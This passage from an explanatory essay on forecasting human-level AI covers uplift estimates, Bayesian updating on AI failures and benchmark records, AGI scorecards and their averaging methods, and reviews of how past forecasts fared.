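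The February 2027 date needs the most caution. The forecasters ran their model many times with different settings and discarded every run that did not match the METR estimate. The remaining runs use settings that they had considered improbable in August. A result to which the model gave such a low probability could also mean that its structure is wrong, and discarding runs can't correct that. The date was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because matching both figures implied slower growth than in most of the runs that matched only the November one. Lifland and colleagues explored why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

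The uplift reports had also become harder to interpret. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If 12 were the true coding uplift, Kokotajlo's simple formula would put AC only four months away. But METR collected the reports through informal polls and interviews, and they covered all of each person's work, not just coding. Employees may also feel 12 times as productive because AI lets them take on extra work of little value.

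Even honest self-reports may not match the pace of research, which also depends on computing power and how long experiments take. The forecasters therefore consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress far more significant than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity.

The November dates depend heavily on METR's estimate, which was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, and it wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. As forecasters have moved from time horizons to uplift and then to the overall pace of research, their forecasts have come closer to what matters for the date but have also depended more on figures that only the AI companies can supply.

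## How far a failure should move a forecast

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all used judgement to adjust their model's dates, and many people who forecast human-level AI have no model. When a chatbot makes an absurd mistake or an AI breaks a record, these forecasters must decide how much to change their minds. They can use probability theory to work out what their assumptions imply, but no formula can determine how much weight to give the evidence.

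### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by 2032 (short timelines) as after it (long timelines). A mistake favours long timelines only as far as it is likelier if they are true. Bayes' theorem puts this in terms of odds:

new odds on short timelines = old odds × (chance of the evidence if timelines are short / chance if they are long)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The table starts from even odds, and all its probabilities are invented for illustration.

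| Evidence | Chance if short | Chance if long | Likelihood ratio | New belief in short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model makes an isolated blunder | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 46% |
| A class of error survives three generations of models despite efforts to fix it | 30% | 80% | 0.38 | 27% |
| That class of error largely disappears | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| A new model sets a record on a popular benchmark | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

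Isolated blunders should barely move a forecast, because even an AI a few years from human level would probably make some. A new benchmark record should barely move it either, since records fall often and would do so whether human-level AI were near or far off. A persistent error should move it much more, because companies have tried to remove it and failed.

The third row follows from the second. If an error has a 30% chance of surviving when timelines are short, it has a 70% chance of disappearing. To be consistent, a forecaster who would drop to 27% if hallucinations persisted must also be willing to rise to 78% if companies largely got rid of them.

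People can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different probabilities. Someone who began at 80% would fall to 60% on learning of the persistent error, while someone who began at 20% would fall to 9%. They may also disagree about how likely such an error would be to survive even if timelines were short, and much of the argument about AI's failures is in effect about this number. A trend forecaster might put it at 60% and fall from 50% only to 43%. Someone who shared Marcus's view might put it at 10% and fall from 50% to 11%.

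How far a failure should move a forecast also depends on the milestone. For instance, poor mental arithmetic is almost no evidence about when an Automated Coder will arrive, because it could run a program to do its sums.

### Evidence that looks stronger than it is

The blunders that people share online are a poor sample of what AI does. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day and makes an absurd mistake in one of every 100,000. That is 100 mistakes a day, and a few will be funny enough to spread. A model ten times as reliable would still make ten a day. An embarrassing screenshot is almost certain to appear whether human-level AI is near or far off, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The error rate in a random sample of conversations would be much better evidence.

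Ten posts about the same fault should count as one piece of evidence. A forecaster who counted each post as a new fault would multiply the odds by 0.84 ten times and cut the forecast from 50% to 15%, when one fault justifies a cut only to 46%. The overlap can be harder to see when the failures look different. Mistakes in 1,000-digit sums and in the Tower of Hanoi may both come from losing track of a long procedure. Benchmark records overlap too, since one better model can set a dozen of them in a week.

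Companies can train for a benchmark, which makes a record score more likely even if human-level AI is far away. Epoch AI says there are people whose job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

A record score is more informative if someone said beforehand what it would mean. In March 2026 the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out. Leading models scored below 1%. The researcher François Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

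Suppose a rise this fast in benchmark scores was 40% likely if timelines are short and 10% likely if they are long. A forecaster who gave short timelines a 50% probability should then raise it to 80%. But if training on similar games could have produced the same rise with human-level AI still far off, the rise might have been 30% likely under long timelines, and the probability should increase only to 57%.

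### Scorecards and what an average hides

Another approach is to weigh all of an AI's strengths and failures together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests draw on.

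| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from experience, which Patel found missing when he tried to train AI as an assistant. Memory retrieval has two parts. GPT-5 got four of the six points for recalling ideas fluently and none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. Both models got full marks for arithmetic, which is worth two of the ten points for mathematics.

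Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The weights don't estimate how much work a failure prevents or how long it will take to fix. A model that failed every hallucination test but was otherwise perfect would score 96%. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions.

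No official scores for 2026 models seem to exist. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 figures. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to how far AI has to go now.

The total is also an average, so a high score on one ability can make up for a zero on another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, does not allow this, and neither does using the lowest score as the total.

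| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, memory storage at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

The first two profiles have the same average, but the second describes a highly capable system with amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

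The stricter measures, the geometric mean and the lowest score, have their own faults. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 1% would make almost no practical difference, yet it would raise the geometric mean from 0% to 39%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but only because the formula replaces a zero with a tiny positive number. The lowest score reflects only the worst ability, so it would have shown no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

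Fourati prefers to average over a range of lenient and strict means, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. Fourati supports this choice by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored a similar 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on those puzzles, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Fourati's measure cannot rise above about 38% while any ability stays at zero, so the earlier match was probably a coincidence unless GPT-5.5 had acquired a long-term memory.

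*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg, proposes a framework that works much like judging an AI by its lowest score. It would compare the AI's performance on ten cognitive faculties with that of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. An AI that beat the median person on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, and one that fell below the median on any of them would probably struggle in some. The researchers want the test questions kept private so that companies cannot train on them, and they want independent checks of the results. They have not published scores for any real model.

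How much a score of zero matters may also differ between people and machines. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and a person who could form no new memories could hardly hold a job. But coding agents became useful while they still relied on written notes for memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that nobody has established whether human test items measure the same property in a machine as in a person.

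To date human-level AI from a scorecard, forecasters must estimate how quickly each gap will close. Khoja and Hiscott did this in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025). They expected ordinary engineering to deal with hallucinations and with weak vision and hearing, but thought continual learning would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, who helped write the scorecard, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja became more confident in this forecast after seeing newer models.

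A model needs more than half marks on every ability to score above 95%, so that threshold rules out a model with complete amnesia, but it would still admit one that fails every hallucination test. A year later, the low error rates of Google's newest models support Khoja and Hiscott's view of hallucinations, at least for short answers from memory. The breakthrough in continual learning had not happened by August.

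Marcus, who also co-wrote the scorecard, does not expect AGI this decade, partly because he had a more demanding definition in mind. Two people who agree on every score in the table can also disagree about how hard it is to raise a score from zero to ten.

### How forecasts of 2025 turned out

Past forecasts offer some evidence about whose judgement to trust. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

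| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

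The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but underestimated revenue, which was almost twice their estimate. Many also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for RE-Bench but only 58% of the time for revenue. The revenue forecasts were too low partly because of an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI calculates that most would still have been too low with the correct one.

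The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). The 2025 benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's timelines.

Epoch AI adds that someone can expect benchmark scores to soar and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they doubt that the scores measure progress towards it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. A forecaster like Erdil considers a new record about equally likely whether human-level AI is near or decades away, so a record should barely move the forecast. Evidence of what AI does outside tests should move it more. Patel had remarked that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long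 timelines predicted. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness.

OpenAI's o3 surprised forecasters while the survey was open by raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast went from about 30% too low before the announcement to about 10% too high after it, so forecasters overreacted slightly but still became more accurate. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so some of the surprise came from a difference in testing.

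### Wiblin's tally

In July 2026 Wiblin went through eight pieces of evidence from the year so far and asked how far each had surprised him. Five moved him towards earlier dates:

- Useful AI agents arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research.
- The Mythos model brought capabilities forward by about three months.
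- Letting models work for longer on a problem cost less than he had thought.

One forecaster moved his date for human-level AI later because AI remained weak at messy work. METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months, which impressed him but did not change his forecast because he had expected it. He was unsure what to make of OpenAI's disproof of a famous geometry conjecture in May, since he already expected AI to excel at mathematics and the model had worked methodically through known techniques. Sudden insight would have impressed him more, because companies do not directly train models for it.

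Together these moved his AGI date about one year earlier. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027 and thought it began to look plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he found 2028 plausible, though he still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Three of the five items favoring an earlier date largely concern the success of one company, Anthropic, so they overlap, and the five-to-one count justifies a smaller move than it might seem to.

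The item about cost corrected his own mistake. In January he had argued that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from using more computing power on each question, and that AI was on course to cost more than the people it replaced. An analysis by Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, successful AI work had stayed at about 3% of the human cost even as the tasks grew longer. The models were using far more computing power mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs.

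Wiblin also said he would make a really big update if the AI-run shop and café began to turn a profit and compete with human managers. He said another speed-up in Anthropic's progress would be a big deal too. METR reported one in November, so by his own standard his July date is now probably too late.

### The sceptics' record

Few sceptics put a date on the claim that some error will persist or hold AI back, so their track record is short. The best-known case is the October 2025 view that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or gained continual learning. The coding agents of that December changed many minds, including Karpathy's. Continual learning was still missing, as the sceptics had predicted, but they had underestimated what agents could do without it. However, no AI has yet shown that it can take over a whole job such as managing a café.

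Some of Epoch AI's respondents made a similar mistake about OSWorld. They gave low forecasts because they thought its tasks required an understanding of images, which language models lacked. The best system beat the median forecast by more than 12 points. Epoch AI explains that an AI can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, so the weakness was real but mattered less than these respondents thought.

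A more modest prediction has held up. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that barriers such as hallucinations and continual learning made a score of 100% unlikely within a year. Nobody has published a newer score, but a system that still depended on notes in August would not have received the maximum score for memory.

Optimists have made wrong predictions too. The writer of Epoch AI's review had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, but they reached only 40.7%. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, thought scores above 50% were plausible by the same date. The record was 48.4% in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), so they were only slightly early. A handful of cases can't show which side forecasts better, especially since people share failed predictions selectively, as they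 do chatbots' blunders.

The cases are a reason to raise the invented figure of 30% for the chance that a class of error survives even though timelines are short. Agents became useful without continual learning, and OSWorld scores rose sharply despite weak vision, so serious weaknesses and fast progress evidently go together more often than many sceptics assumed. If the figure were 50%, a persistent error would lower a forecaster's belief in short timelines from 50% to 38%, rather than to 27%.
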